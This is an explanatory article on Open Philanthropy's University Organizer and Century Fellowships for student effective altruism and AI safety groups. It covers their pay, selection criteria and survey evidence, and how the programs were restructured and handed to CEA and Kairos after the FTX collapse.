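# Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship and its restructuring after the FTX collapse

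## What the two fellowships offered, and to whom

The University Organizer Fellowship, run by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy from mid-2022 to July 2025, paid people to run student groups on effective altruism, AI safety and related subjects. A smaller and more generous program, the Century Fellowship, gave two years of support to a few people early in their careers, some of whom worked on student groups full time. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, got most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Both fellowships opened a few months before the collapse in November 2022 of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a large donor to many of the same causes. Within three years Open Philanthropy had closed both fellowships and handed the funding of most student groups to two nonprofits.

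Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its student groups run reading courses, discussions, talks and retreats, and many of their members later choose careers with the movement's priorities in mind. AI safety groups run similar activities on a narrower subject, the risk that advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, and some also do technical research. Students can join an AI safety group without any interest in EA's moral philosophy.

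Most of the organizers who run these groups are students. They have to learn a difficult subject well enough to lead discussions about it with clever peers. They also mentor members, manage other volunteers, put on large events and settle disputes, usually without a manager and while studying for a degree.

### CEA gives up its program

Until 2022 the nonprofit Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) paid organizers at selected leading universities, which it called focus universities. When CEA dropped this work, the head of its groups team attributed the decision to a lack of focus. In one year the team had tried to serve the focus universities, new university groups, and groups in key cities and countries. Demand for basic services at the focus universities more than tripled in that time, and hiring to keep up left the team little capacity to find out what organizers wanted. Organizers had said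 they wanted more management, for instance, but weekly remote management calls worked less well than the team had hoped.

CEA thought it was doing better with the 32 young groups it was supporting through its University Group Accelerator Program, which users rated 9.1 out of 10. Full-time organizers at the most established campuses, Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford, were less positive. In January 2022 CEA asked them to rate 13 kinds of support from CEA and 8 kinds from other people on a scale from 1 to 7. CEA's support averaged 4.2, and support from others averaged 5.1. In a separate survey, organizers of earlier-stage groups at focus universities gave average ratings of 4.8 and 5.4.

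These numbers are rough. CEA described the first set of respondents only as "some full-time group organizers", and noted that it had divided its own services more finely than other people's, which may have lowered its average. Some of the retreats on the list were meant for less involved organizers. Still, the gap ran in the same direction in both surveys. The outsiders whose help the organizers rated included Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, whose team was about to take over the funding.

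CEA also suspected that its presence had kept others from experimenting, since it seemed to "own" the field. It kept its programs for new groups and for city and national groups, and it referred focus-university organizers to Open Philanthropy if they wanted to be paid. CEA called this a tactical change in where the money came from, and said it was as keen on the work as before.

### What the University Organizer Fellowship covered

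In August 2022 Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, in *[AMA] Announcing Open Phil’s University Group Organizer and Century Fellowships*, described how the new arrangement would differ from CEA's. Open Philanthropy could fund groups at any college or university in any country. Groups could focus on EA, AI safety, existential risk (roughly, threats to humanity's survival), forecasting or rationality (the study of how to reason well). The money came from Open Philanthropy's budget for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, but EA groups concerned mainly with present-day problems such as global poverty could still apply.

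The fellowship paid only for organizers' time and group expenses. Open Philanthropy offered no mentoring or retreats, and referred organizers who wanted such support to CEA's accelerator program and to outside projects such as the Global Challenges Project. Zabel admitted that her team had set aside less capacity for this work than CEA had, and worried that slow decisions would delay good projects.

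Open Philanthropy at first described eligible groups as those working on topics "relevant to improving the long-term future". It later asked for groups working on preventing global catastrophic risks, and listed advanced AI first, ahead of biosecurity, EA and forecasting. By December 2024, Open Philanthropy reported, the vast majority of the fellowship's funding outside EA groups went to groups focused on AI safety.

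### Whom Bergal wanted to fund

Bergal, who wrote the announcement's section on selection, looked for four main qualities in organizers. They should be truth-seeking and open-minded, understand their group's subject well or at least know the limits of their understanding, and genuinely care about the group. They should also have enough social skill that people would not find them very off-putting, which she noted is a much lower bar than being outgoing. Conscientiousness, friendliness, strategic judgment and ambition also helped.

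Bergal thought an ambitious organizer with a weak grasp of the material could be a greater risk than an unambitious one, because the ambitious one would misrepresent important ideas to more people and put off the promising ones among them. When a reader asked which virtue she would rather see more of, she chose truth-seeking and said the choice did not feel close, partly because EA groups had already had a big push toward ambition. She preferred groups with a small core of members and a lot of serious discussion to groups that focused mostly on recruiting.

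She relaxed the first two criteria in three situations:

- The group had other core organizers who met them and wanted this person on board.
- The person did mainly operational work, away from students.
- The group was somewhere geographically and culturally remote, where few people had met the ideas, a better organizer was unlikely to turn up soon, and a weak one would have less effect on the wider community.

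By the time of the announcement, Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 (60%) of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly. That is a fairly high acceptance rate for a program described as having high standards, though it covers only the first few months. Bergal thought it plausible that the team would later decide its bar had been too strict or too lax.

The application was designed to be easy. Prior experience helped but was seldom decisive, and a group could have any number of paid organizers. In answers on the EA Forum, abergal urged anyone who organized for more than five hours a semester to consider applying, even if they would have done the work unpaid. She said that funding generally leads people to do better work and shows other students that organizing does not require large sacrifices.

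### The pay

The early pay scale caused some confusion because it gave annual figures for full-time work, when hardly anyone worked full time. Bergal said in August 2022 that most grants were for 15 hours a week or less and that she did not expect undergraduates to organize for 40. Part-time organizers received the annual figure prorated by hours. By about the end of 2024, Open Philanthropy was quoting hourly rates for part-time organizers and monthly rates for full-time ones.

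| Organizer | Early scale (full-time year) | Later scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US undergraduate | $45,000–80,000 | $21–27 an hour |
| US non-undergraduate, part-time | $60,000–95,000, pro rata | $25–32 an hour |
| US non-undergraduate, full-time | $60,000–95,000 | $5,500–7,000 a month |
| UK undergraduate | £31,800–47,800 | £15–19 an hour |
| UK non-undergraduate, part-time | £35,800–55,900, pro rata | £18–23 an hour |
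| UK non-undergraduate, full-time | £35,800–55,900 | £4,000–5,000 a month |

Most grantees stayed under 15 hours a week, so suppose an American undergraduate organized for 10 hours a week over 30 weeks of term. At the later rate, the student would receive $6,300 to $8,100 for those 300 hours. Assuming a full-time year is 2,000 hours, the early scale works out at $22.50 to $40 an hour, so the same student would have received $6,750 to $12,000. The bottom of the range fell slightly, and the top fell by about a third.

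The pay reduction affected part-time organizers, most of them students. For full-time organizers, the later monthly rates work out to $66,000–84,000 a year in the United States, within the old range, with up to 25% more for work that needed technical expertise. In Britain they work out to £48,000–60,000 a year, higher than before at both ends.

Open Philanthropy generally paid these stipends as lump-sum grants to individuals, who were not its employees or contractors. It did not pay for work already done. Fellows could spend up to a tenth of their paid time on learning, such as reading machine learning papers, as long as the material was not introductory. Groups could also get separate funding for food, supplies and other expenses, commonly between $2,000 and $40,000 a year.

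### Where the money went

By April 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5,873,322 to members of the University Organizer Fellowship. The program ran for more than another year before Open Philanthropy closed it and passed most AI safety groups to the nonprofit Kairos, so the final total must be higher.

The list of places accompanying this figure has more than a hundred names, a few of them repeated under different spellings. An even split would give each place roughly $50,000 over about two years, but Open Philanthropy published no breakdown, and the real amounts surely varied a good deal. Open Philanthropy evidently meant its promise to fund groups anywhere, since the list includes Stanford, Yale, Princeton and Cambridge as well as Lupane State University in Zimbabwe, Hanoi University of Science and Technology, Ateneo de Manila, the University of Nigeria, and several city groups,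 among them Munich and Albuquerque.

The list includes Harvard and Oxford but not MIT. MIT's absence is little indication of how much Open Philanthropy spent on students there, because it also funded student groups outside the fellowship, including large grants at Harvard and MIT. Most of the Harvard and MIT grants went through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI safety work around the two universities. In November 2023, it received $550,000 for AI safety education and outreach to Harvard students, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* grant record. Good Ventures also recorded grants to the nonprofit of $612,470 a month later for the operating costs and office of the student group MIT AI Alignment, and $1,170,000 in October 2024 for the MIT group and its Harvard counterpart.

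Those three grants to AI safety groups at two neighboring universities total about $2.33 million, two-fifths of what the fellowship had paid out across its whole list of grants by April 2024. Open Philanthropy also made smaller grants of $143,751 for the MIT group's office space and $151,678 for the Harvard group's lease. A further $387,741 went to outreach and educational programs that included support for both groups, according to Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building*.

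Oxford's separate grants were much smaller. Open Philanthropy gave £10,540 to Catherine Brewer for the OxAI Safety Hub, a new group building the AI safety community there, and Good Ventures recorded £23,575 for the Oxford AI Safety Initiative's use of a shared office. A total of Open Philanthropy's spending on student groups should therefore include grants made outside the fellowship, at least for the two Massachusetts campuses.

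### The Century Fellowship

The Century Fellowship funded individuals more than projects. According to Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship*, each fellow received at least $100,000 a year for two years, plus $10,000 a year for personal development and, in the United States, $14,050 a year for health insurance and the tax on it. Fellows could also get legal and tax advice, at least a month in a shared office with meals if space allowed, and seed funding for a new organization with up to five full-time collaborators. Fellows who supported student groups automatically got $100,000 a year for group expenses, two and a half times the top of the University Organizer Fellowship's usual range.

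Fellows could change their plans, take a job (the fellowship then topped up their salary to $100,000) or leave early with three more months of funding. The fellowship could be renewed for another two years. Open Philanthropy judged applicants on career stage, commitment, aptitude and ambition, so the quality that Bergal treated as a bonus in a student organizer was a formal requirement here. Fellows had to work full time, which ruled out nearly all current undergraduates. Bergal said the bar was much higher than the one she would generally apply to a specific project, and many applicants who fell short received ordinary grants instead. The program stopped taking applications in September 2023.

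Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* lists eight fellows and puts the cost at $1,889,027 over two years. That total excludes Ashley Lin, who worked on finding and training talented young people and received funding from the Atlas Fellowship, a high school scholarship program Lin had co-founded. The cost for the other seven averaged about $270,000 each. An American fellow's basic stipend, development money and health payment alone would come to $248,100 over the two years.

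Three of the eight had run student groups. Kuhan Jeyapragasan had led Stanford's EA group and co-founded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and went on to work on university programs for CEA in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Olivia Jimenez had run Columbia's EA group and moved into AI safety outreach at technical universities, including a $25,000 research contest and several workshops. Julia Karbing had run EA Oxford for a year. She used the fellowship to start the AI Safety Hub, an organization for building up the AI safety field. Open Philanthropy gave the Hub a further $203,959 in two grants.

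Others were closer to research. Hjalmar Wijk left a doctorate at Oxford for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and led its work on which capabilities pose the greatest risks. Joshua Clymer took leave from a mathematics degree at Columbia to do AI safety research with mentors. Jack Ryan, a Stanford mathematics graduate, was looking for projects on the risks of advanced AI. Isaac Dunn planned to help build the longtermist movement after a doctorate in computer science. Bergal said that one of the original arguments for the fellowship had been to make community building a more viable career, but that she did not know what mix of organizers, researchers and entrepreneurs it would end up with. In this first cohort, only Jeyapragasan and Jimenez were clearly still working with university students.

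## The case for funding student groups, and the evidence behind it

Claire Zabel wrote the half of the August 2022 announcement that explained why Open Philanthropy wanted to pay organizers well. Her reasoning comes down to four claims:

1. Student groups steer people into careers that Open Philanthropy values highly.
2. Some groups do this much better than others, even at top universities.
3. Differences between organizers account for much of that gap.
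4. Better pay attracts better organizers and keeps them.

If all of this is true, a little extra money for organizers could bring many more people into work the funder cared about. Bergal and Zabel cited survey research as evidence that groups were valuable and that their results varied widely between schools. Zabel inferred from this variation that moderate differences in organizers' quality could greatly affect how many promising people a group helped. That may well be right, but the variation alone doesn't establish it, because groups also differ in their age, in the students around them and in who works nearby. Oxford, for instance, had two research institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, where many people did the work the funder cared about.

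Zabel's evidence on the effect of pay was anecdotal. Her team had heard of many promising people who had been put off or demotivated by low offers, some of whom had taken paths that seemed less valuable to her. She argued that strong organizers usually have other options with more prestige and security, so longer-term support should help to keep them.

She also worried that generous pay would attract people who did not share the funder's goals. She didn't mind this in principle, since "we're funding work, not feelings", but a group's results are hard to measure and her team had little time for vetting. An organizer who cares about the goals is less likely to leave for a better offer or quietly start using the group for something else. Zabel hoped that a larger team would catch most people who only pretended to share the goals. But if a funder can't measure results well enough to spot a bad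 organizer, it also can't easily tell whether higher pay has worked.

### When a raise pays for itself

Zabel gave the example of raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour, if doing so made the group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than of median quality. She thought a median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. She was "pretty confident" that such a raise would be cost-effective, leaving aside the other risks of funding. She was less sure that the raise would have that effect, and called it an experiment worth trying for a few years.

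She didn't say how many hours the organizer works. At 300 hours a year, as in the earlier pay example, the raise costs $4,500 a year. A funder would have to give 20 such raises, for a total of $90,000, to expect one extra very strong group for one year. The raise is worth it only if a very strong group is worth at least $90,000 a year more than a median one.

Most groups have several organizers, though, and a funder that raises its rates raises them for everybody. If the 5 points are the effect on the group of paying all its organizers more, the price rises in proportion to their number:

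| Paid organizers | Extra cost a year at 300 hours each | Cost per extra strong group-year | The same at 450 hours each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $4,500 | $90,000 | $135,000 |
| 3 | $13,500 | $270,000 | $405,000 |
| 5 | $22,500 | $450,000 | $675,000 |

If each organizer's raise added its own 5 points, the price would stay at $90,000 no matter how many organizers there were. Zabel's example doesn't make clear which of these she meant, and nobody had measured either effect.

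The $90,000 can be compared with a target CEA later set for groups in a pilot university program, which was at least eight new highly engaged people a year who take significant actions based on EA principles. Suppose a very strong group meets that target and a median group gets halfway. At $90,000 per organizer, the four additional people would cost $22,500 each if the group has one organizer and $112,500 each if it has five. These figures give only a sense of scale, because they rest on a target rather than measured results, and a highly engaged student is still some way from a career.

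Some estimates of the benefit have been very large. CEA once expected each of its campus specialists to produce roughly ten people a year who would go on to high-impact careers. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, estimated that such a career is worth millions of dollars. The EA Forum post *We need more discussion and clarity on how university groups* combined the two estimates, which would make a specialist at a top university worth tens of millions of dollars a year. The post pointed out that CEA had not adjusted for what would have happened anyway, and that doing so could cut the figure several-fold. If somebody better would otherwise have run the group, the value could be negative. Inputs this high would justify almost any raise, which is a good reason to be wary of them.

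Open Philanthropy kept its own estimates private, partly because they contained sensitive judgments about the value of different kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* publicly models a student group at a top university, but it counts only benefits to technical research, and the Center meant the model to support decisions, not determine them. Outsiders can therefore calculate what a strong group-year would cost on Zabel's assumptions, but they can't check Open Philanthropy's estimate of its value.

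### Groups about AI safety alone

Zabel also wanted to fund groups that skipped EA altogether. She thought most people working on longtermist projects had come to them through EA-style philosophical reasoning, and had then spent a great deal of time and money leading others along the same route. She doubted they would have chosen that route from scratch. Someone who first met a convincing empirical case that dangerous AI might arrive soon would probably just tell relevant people about AI. It would seem strange to persuade them of a moral philosophy first, in the hope that some would go on to accept longtermism and then settle on AI, since people would drop out at each step.

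She also did not think the philosophy was necessary. Most people already feel that human extinction would be terrible and that preventing it would be good, she argued, pointing to all the fantasy and science fiction about heroes trying to do so. Farm animal welfare and global health had long attracted valuable people who were not committed effective altruists, and AI safety might do the same. Other students might accept the philosophy and still find a general EA group a waste of time.

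Some of her reasons were more practical. Groups seemed strongest when their organizers knew and loved the subject, and organizers' interests vary, so a funder that accepts more subjects should find more strong organizers. EA's associations with cost-effectiveness and global poverty also seemed a poor fit for longtermist work, which at the time had plenty of money but few people. An AI safety group could pay its organizers well with less awkwardness, since students already link the subject with the highly paid technology industry and the group doesn't imply that it is the best use of money. Because hardly anyone had tried such groups, Open Philanthropy would learn something from funding them even if they failed.

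This part of the argument has held up fairly well. Bergal (2026) writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that before 2023 many more of the people doing valuable AI safety work had come in through EA, and that people now more often encounter AI safety directly. But AI has become much more prominent since 2022, so some of this shift would presumably have happened without student groups.

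### The 2020 survey

The most detailed public evidence on the value of groups comes from an invitation-only survey that Eli Rose and Zabel ran for Open Philanthropy between September and November 2020. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend others whose careers had come to look especially valuable since mid-2017. The guidelines said these advisors should be willing to give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to stop a person they recommended from being "magically blocked" from the field.

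The survey took about three hours and paid $200. Of the 242 people invited, 217 (nearly 90%) responded, so the few who didn't can't have distorted the results much. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger worry. Some of the advisors worked at organizations that the survey asked about, and the selection favored people who already knew EA ideas or had close ties to the community.

Respondents rated 34 organizations, pieces of writing and meeting places connected with EA, and Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into "impact points". An influence got 1 point for slightly helping a respondent, 3 for helping and 10 for helping a lot. Each respondent could give the highest rating at most three times. Ratings of harm subtracted points on the same scale. If someone chose both "slightly hindered" and "helped", Open Philanthropy averaged the two scores, −1 and 3, to get 1 point.

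A weighted version multiplied each person's points by a private guess at how much good that person's career would do. A group that helped one person a lot and three people slightly would earn 13 unweighted points. If Open Philanthropy gave the first person a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 1, the group would earn 43 weighted points.

Of the respondents, 155 had had some contact with a local or university group, and between them they mentioned 66 groups. For these individual scores the staff also read the written answers, and in eight cases they changed a respondent's rating to fit. Open Philanthropy then worked out how the groups' points were spread:

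| Groups | Share of groups' points, unweighted | Share, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten highest-scoring groups | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at 15 top universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

These are shares of the credit that went to groups. Zabel reported in her announcement that EA groups received 6–7% of the credit that respondents gave to all EA and EA-adjacent sources, and that two-thirds to three-quarters of that went to student groups. She didn't name the survey, but the fractions match the 2020 results. Student groups therefore received roughly 4–5% of the total credit, and groups at the four leading universities received roughly 3–4%. The total excludes parents, temperament and everything else unrelated to EA.

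No influence on the list got more than 10% of the points, so that figure is larger than it sounds. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts were more than a hundred times as important as the rest. In the results, the best performers got about 40 times as many points as the worst.

Groups also ranked higher when respondents were not shown a list. The survey first asked respondents to name the four things in their lives, of any kind, that had most increased their expected positive impact. On the weighted measures drawn from these open questions, groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours. When respondents were shown the list, groups came fourth or seventh. Rose tended to distrust the prompted answers more, because people asked whether an organization helped them may instead answer whether they like it, but recommended giving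 the measures about equal weight. That seems fair, since nobody knows which kind of question people answer more accurately.

### How far the survey supports the argument

The survey provides decent support for the claim that student groups mattered to people who later did work Open Philanthropy valued, but much weaker support for the rest of Zabel's argument.

Rose acknowledged in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the data came mainly from success stories. Students whom a group had bored or repelled were unlikely to appear in a sample of people with promising longtermist careers, so Rose and Zabel's survey could not have detected much of the harm that Bergal feared from weak organizers.

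The credit is also self-reported, and impact points don't account for what would have happened otherwise. A student who would have found AI safety through a blog a year later can truthfully say that a group helped a lot. Open Philanthropy knew who had given which answers, so some respondents may have wanted to please a large funder. Some had founded or run the groups they praised, and a few of these said that running the group was part of how it had affected them, which is a real benefit of student groups but different from what an ordinary member gets.

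The four leading universities' share is large partly because their groups were much older than some others at top universities, which started only in 2016 or later, and so had had more time to influence people. Rose still thought the uneven results suggested that much more could be done at places such as Princeton and MIT.

MIT's result makes it hard to infer a group's value from these numbers. According to Open Philanthropy, 7% of respondents had been undergraduates there, against 8% each for Oxford and Cambridge, which had nearly three times as many undergraduates. An MIT undergraduate was therefore about twice as likely to be in the survey, although the Oxford and Cambridge groups were among those that received most of the credit. Perhaps a strong MIT group would have produced even more such people, as Rose hoped. Or perhaps many students of this kind enter the field without much help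 from a group. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for how much a funder should pay.

A separate, broader survey, the *EA Survey 2022*, found that highly engaged respondents were more likely than less engaged ones to have first heard of EA through a local or university group. This could be because groups produce commitment, or because people already inclined to commit are more likely to go to meetings.

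The simplest problem is that most of the effects in the 2020 survey, in Rose's view, had happened between 2015 and 2018, years before the University Organizer Fellowship opened. The published results also don't compare paid organizers with unpaid ones, or well-paid organizers with badly paid ones, so somebody could accept every figure in the survey and still think that paying $35 an hour achieves nothing more than paying $20. Open Philanthropy did not ask the organizers it funded what the stipends had done for them until later.

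### The 2023 survey and Bergal's wider case

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, and Bergal published some of its results in her 2026 post. The 329 people in her table were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so. They included staff at AI companies, staff at AI safety organizations and promising people at the start of their careers. When asked to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career paths, 82 (25%) listed a university group, compared with 20% for 80,000 Hours and 12% for the EA Global and EAGx conferences. At least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding appeared on 60% of the lists.

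The 25% is a share of people, while the 4–5% that student groups got in 2020 is a share of credit, so the difference is not a sudden leap. If all 329 respondents listed four influences, there were 1,316 entries, and the 82 for university groups were about 6% of them. "University group" is also a category covering many separate groups, while 80,000 Hours is a single organization. The category's place at the top of the table shows that university groups matter collectively, but it doesn't help a funder choose between them.

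Bergal acknowledged that her team had found survey respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity building themselves, and that respondents may have been thinking about programs the funder supported because the funder was asking. Her team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data. The survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, so at best it covered the fellowship's first few months.

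The post also includes nine people's accounts of how they came to work on AI risk or on building the field. Six of them credited a student group or the community around one. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought the Harvard AI Safety Team had probably made a real difference, and that without it he would have been "more depressed and confused". Gabriel Wu, who went on to OpenAI, remembered Harvard students pushing him to apply for things. Ryan Kidd, who directs the research mentorship program MATS, ranked the EA group at the University of Queensland first among his influences. Catherine Brewer described a smaller effect, estimating that having people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety may have made Brewer interested about six months sooner.

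Bergal said that she had to some extent cherry-picked these stories, and two of the nine people, including Brewer, work for Coefficient Giving. The stories still give some idea of what people mean when they credit a group. Often they meant friends who took the problem seriously and someone who told them to apply for the next program. Only Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, clearly credited money, saying that personal grants had left him with no excuse for not working on the problem. However, at least one of those grants paid for research, and he didn't mention organizing a group.

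Bergal's larger argument is that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do this work for life has nearly doubled their own contribution. How worthwhile this is depends on how valuable the persuader's own work would have been and how easily people can be persuaded. Bergal took the surveys and stories as evidence that fairly simple programs reliably change careers. Her main conclusion was that many recent hires at AI safety organizations would do more good by starting or joining capacity-building organizations. This falls well short of justifying hourly pay for undergraduates, and she didn't claim that it did.

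In a short appendix, Bergal wrote that capacity building can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience, alienating people who might have been sympathetic, or giving power to people who make the field worse. She counted the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, among the substantial harms. Her best guess was that the good had still clearly outweighed the bad, but she called this an intuition, gave no calculation and mostly left the opposing arguments aside.

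In the comments, one reader suggested that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of earlier efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk, then such efforts have probably done more harm than good so far. Others answered that anyone who blames the movement for the AI companies must also credit it with the wider concern about AI's dangers. This dispute is hard to settle with a survey of careers, because whether someone who joins an AI company counts as a success depends on one's view of the company. Kidd reported that MATS alumni worked in safety roles eight times as often as in roles advancing AI's capabilities, but nobody in the discussion had a comparable figure for student groups.

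Better unpublished evidence may exist. In December 2024, Rose announced cuts to the fellowship in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, and wrote that "more recent impact evaluation work" also suggested that student groups were often very effective, but gave no figures. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the evaluation. The 2023 survey may have been part of it. Speaking in *Rekindling the Fire*, CEA's head of groups, Jessica McCurdy, cited an unreleased Open Philanthropy survey in which university groups got more mentions than any other community-building effort, and Bergal's table has the same ranking. CEA, which took over the funding of EA groups, was still working out how to measure such effects in 2026. A new staff member there called measuring career changes and donations a top priority, but said they were still learning.

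## What changed after FTX, and how much FTX explains

The two fellowships were only a few months old when FTX failed. Open Philanthropy lost no money directly, because none of the funds it directed were in FTX or related companies. But the FTX Foundation had quickly become a major funder of longtermist and EA organizations, and Open Philanthropy expected many more funding requests if that money disappeared. It would then have to reject a larger share of them or give less to each.

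Money also looked tighter for reasons other than FTX. Open Philanthropy's available capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because of a drop in Meta's share price. Its spending had been rising and the longtermist community had been growing, and it expected both trends to continue. Even without FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy would have had some reason to raise its funding bar, the expected value for money that a grant must reach.

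### The pause and the new bar

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and "Effective Altruism Community Growth", the area that covered student groups. It kept accepting applications but postponed evaluating most of them. It honored existing commitments and still made some urgent grants that looked very likely to clear a higher bar, especially small ones. A student who needed a few thousand dollars before the next term might have qualified. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published how many organizers had to wait. The fellowship's spending is public only as a running total, so readers can't tell whether spending fell that winter.

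The pause was over by early 2023. Staff had meanwhile worked out a new bar in three steps:

1. They ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, plus some made by funders associated with FTX. Of any two grants, the one they would make if they could make only one ranked higher. They relied on rough estimates of impact and on grantmakers' intuitions, and sometimes ranked the first $1 million of a large grant separately from the next.
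2. They estimated how much they could spend each year if the money for longtermist work had to last 20 to 50 years. They assumed that this work would get 30–50% of all the funding available to Open Philanthropy.
3. They divided the ranked grants into tiers, worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier, and chose a cutoff they could afford.

Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and to fund tier 5 under some conditions, including that the grant not take much staff time to investigate. Of every $100 million in past longtermist grants, about $40 million would clearly have passed, $30 million would have passed only under the conditions, and $30 million would have failed. Open Philanthropy's point estimate was that 55% would have passed, which amounts to counting half of the conditional money.

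Open Philanthropy expected its longtermist spending to stay flat or grow, not shrink by 45%, because so many good projects now had no other funder. It also described the exercise as messy and pragmatic. In theory, it would have estimated the value per dollar of every grant, including future ones, but earlier attempts to do that had not produced recommendations its staff trusted enough to follow.

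Open Philanthropy has published nothing that shows where student groups fell in this ranking. Readers asked for the full list, and people from several organizations offered to have their own tiers made public, but no list seems to have appeared. The percentages don't help much either, because they are shares of dollars, which a few large grants could dominate, and because the University Organizer Fellowship had existed for only the last few months of the period.

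The limited indirect evidence is mixed. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's later announcement of cuts recalled staff describing university group funding as extremely cost-effective, "beating out most other grants by a substantial margin". If the commenter remembered correctly, many student groups would have been well above the funding cutoff. But grants to students take a lot of staff time for their size, which would have counted against any that landed in tier 5.

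The later cut in students' pay is also consistent with a higher bar for funding, since Open Philanthropy had warned in November 2022 that it might give less to projects it had once supported generously. But it gave no reason for the cut, and full-time pay in Britain rose.

### The Century Fellowship closes

The Century Fellowship closed to applications on September 14, 2023, after little more than a year. In a note on *The Century Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy attributed the decision mainly to the program itself "rather than recent changes in the funding landscape". Staff had come to think that shorter grants, or grants tied to specific activities, made more sense in almost all cases, and that keeping a separate program for the few exceptions was a poor use of their time. Open Philanthropy planned to keep supporting people early in their careers through other programs and did not rule out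 reviving this one.

This explanation is plausible, since the fellowship was an unusually loose commitment to people whose plans Open Philanthropy expected to change a lot. But a funder that has just raised its bar has more reason to dislike open-ended grants, and the word "mainly" means that the higher bar may also have contributed. By closing the fellowship, Open Philanthropy also partly retreated from Zabel's argument for longer-term support.

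### From the long-term future to catastrophic risks

The University Organizer Fellowship continued, but Open Philanthropy changed its stated scope from the long-term future to global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had invited rationality groups by name on its earlier page, but did not mention them in the summary on its later one.

The grantmaking area changed its name in much the same way, from "Effective Altruism Community Growth" in November 2022 to "GCR (global catastrophic risks) Capacity Building" by December 2024. A reader could reasonably take this as a sign that Open Philanthropy wanted some distance from EA after the FTX scandal.

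However, in August 2022, three months before FTX failed, Zabel had already argued for funding AI safety groups with no connection to EA. The new wording mostly reflected that argument. EA groups also remained eligible for at least a year after the Century Fellowship closed. The name change probably affected how outsiders saw the program more than which students could get money.

### Good Ventures narrows its focus

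In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default not to enter new ones. Open Philanthropy expected to set a higher bar for any grant that would take up Good Ventures' limited attention. Commenters who tried to work out which causes had lost funding named wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare and research on whether AI systems could have moral status, but none named student groups.

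The decision seems to have had a small effect on the fellowship. Rose wrote that handing over EA groups fit Good Ventures' general interest in pursuing fewer and less demanding strategies. But she called the connection indirect, and said that Good Ventures had not made the decision to hand them over and was not giving up on EA university groups.

This narrowing is also faintly connected to FTX. Moskovitz wrote in the comments that FTX's arrival had felt like progress toward having several large funders, and that he became "quite fixated" on the subject again once FTX was gone. Because he was the main remaining donor, people criticized him or asked him to justify grants, and he said his energy for this was finite. FTX's collapse may therefore have made Good Ventures less willing to support many small programs, which may have made Open Philanthropy more willing to give one up. Each step is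 plausible, but together they only weakly explain what happened to student groups.

### Two handovers

CEA, which had given up funding EA groups in 2022, took it over again in stages. It began paying the two remaining full-time EA organizers in the summer of 2024. Open Philanthropy then accepted applications from other EA groups until December 31, 2024, after which CEA became responsible for their expenses too.

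Rose gave several reasons for the move. Her team's portfolio had grown since mid-2022, and the team often wanted to hand off small-grants programs as it expanded. Funding university groups well took a particularly large effort. CEA already mentored organizers and ran retreats for them, so it would know much more about the applicants. Rose thought Open Philanthropy had been "an okay home for this program" but was not set up to be an excellent one.

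AI safety groups stayed with Open Philanthropy for another seven months, partly because no other organization was an obvious choice to take them over. Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety work, was founded only in mid-2024. By July 2025 Open Philanthropy thought Kairos had a strong team and a good record with student organizers, and handed most of the groups over to it. Open Philanthropy wrote that organizers had benefited from more active support than it had been able to give. Zabel had worried about her team's limited capacity from the beginning.

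The handovers left out volunteer-run student groups that worked on neither EA nor AI safety, such as forecasting clubs. A reader had asked in December 2024 what would happen to groups outside those two areas. When the program closed on July 22, 2025, Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* directed EA groups to CEA and AI safety groups to Kairos, and invited organizations with full-time staff to apply through a general form. CEA doesn't fund groups devoted to a single cause, and Kairos's program covers only AI safety and AI policy.

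### Did FTX cause the restructuring?

The case for blaming FTX rests largely on timing, since both programs ended within three years of its collapse. The scandal also hurt the movement that many of the groups belonged to. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports moderate declines in engagement with CEA's programs in 2023 and 2024, and describes its current strategy as a response to the need to turn the movement around after FTX. Student groups are also less attractive to funders when recruiting for them is harder.

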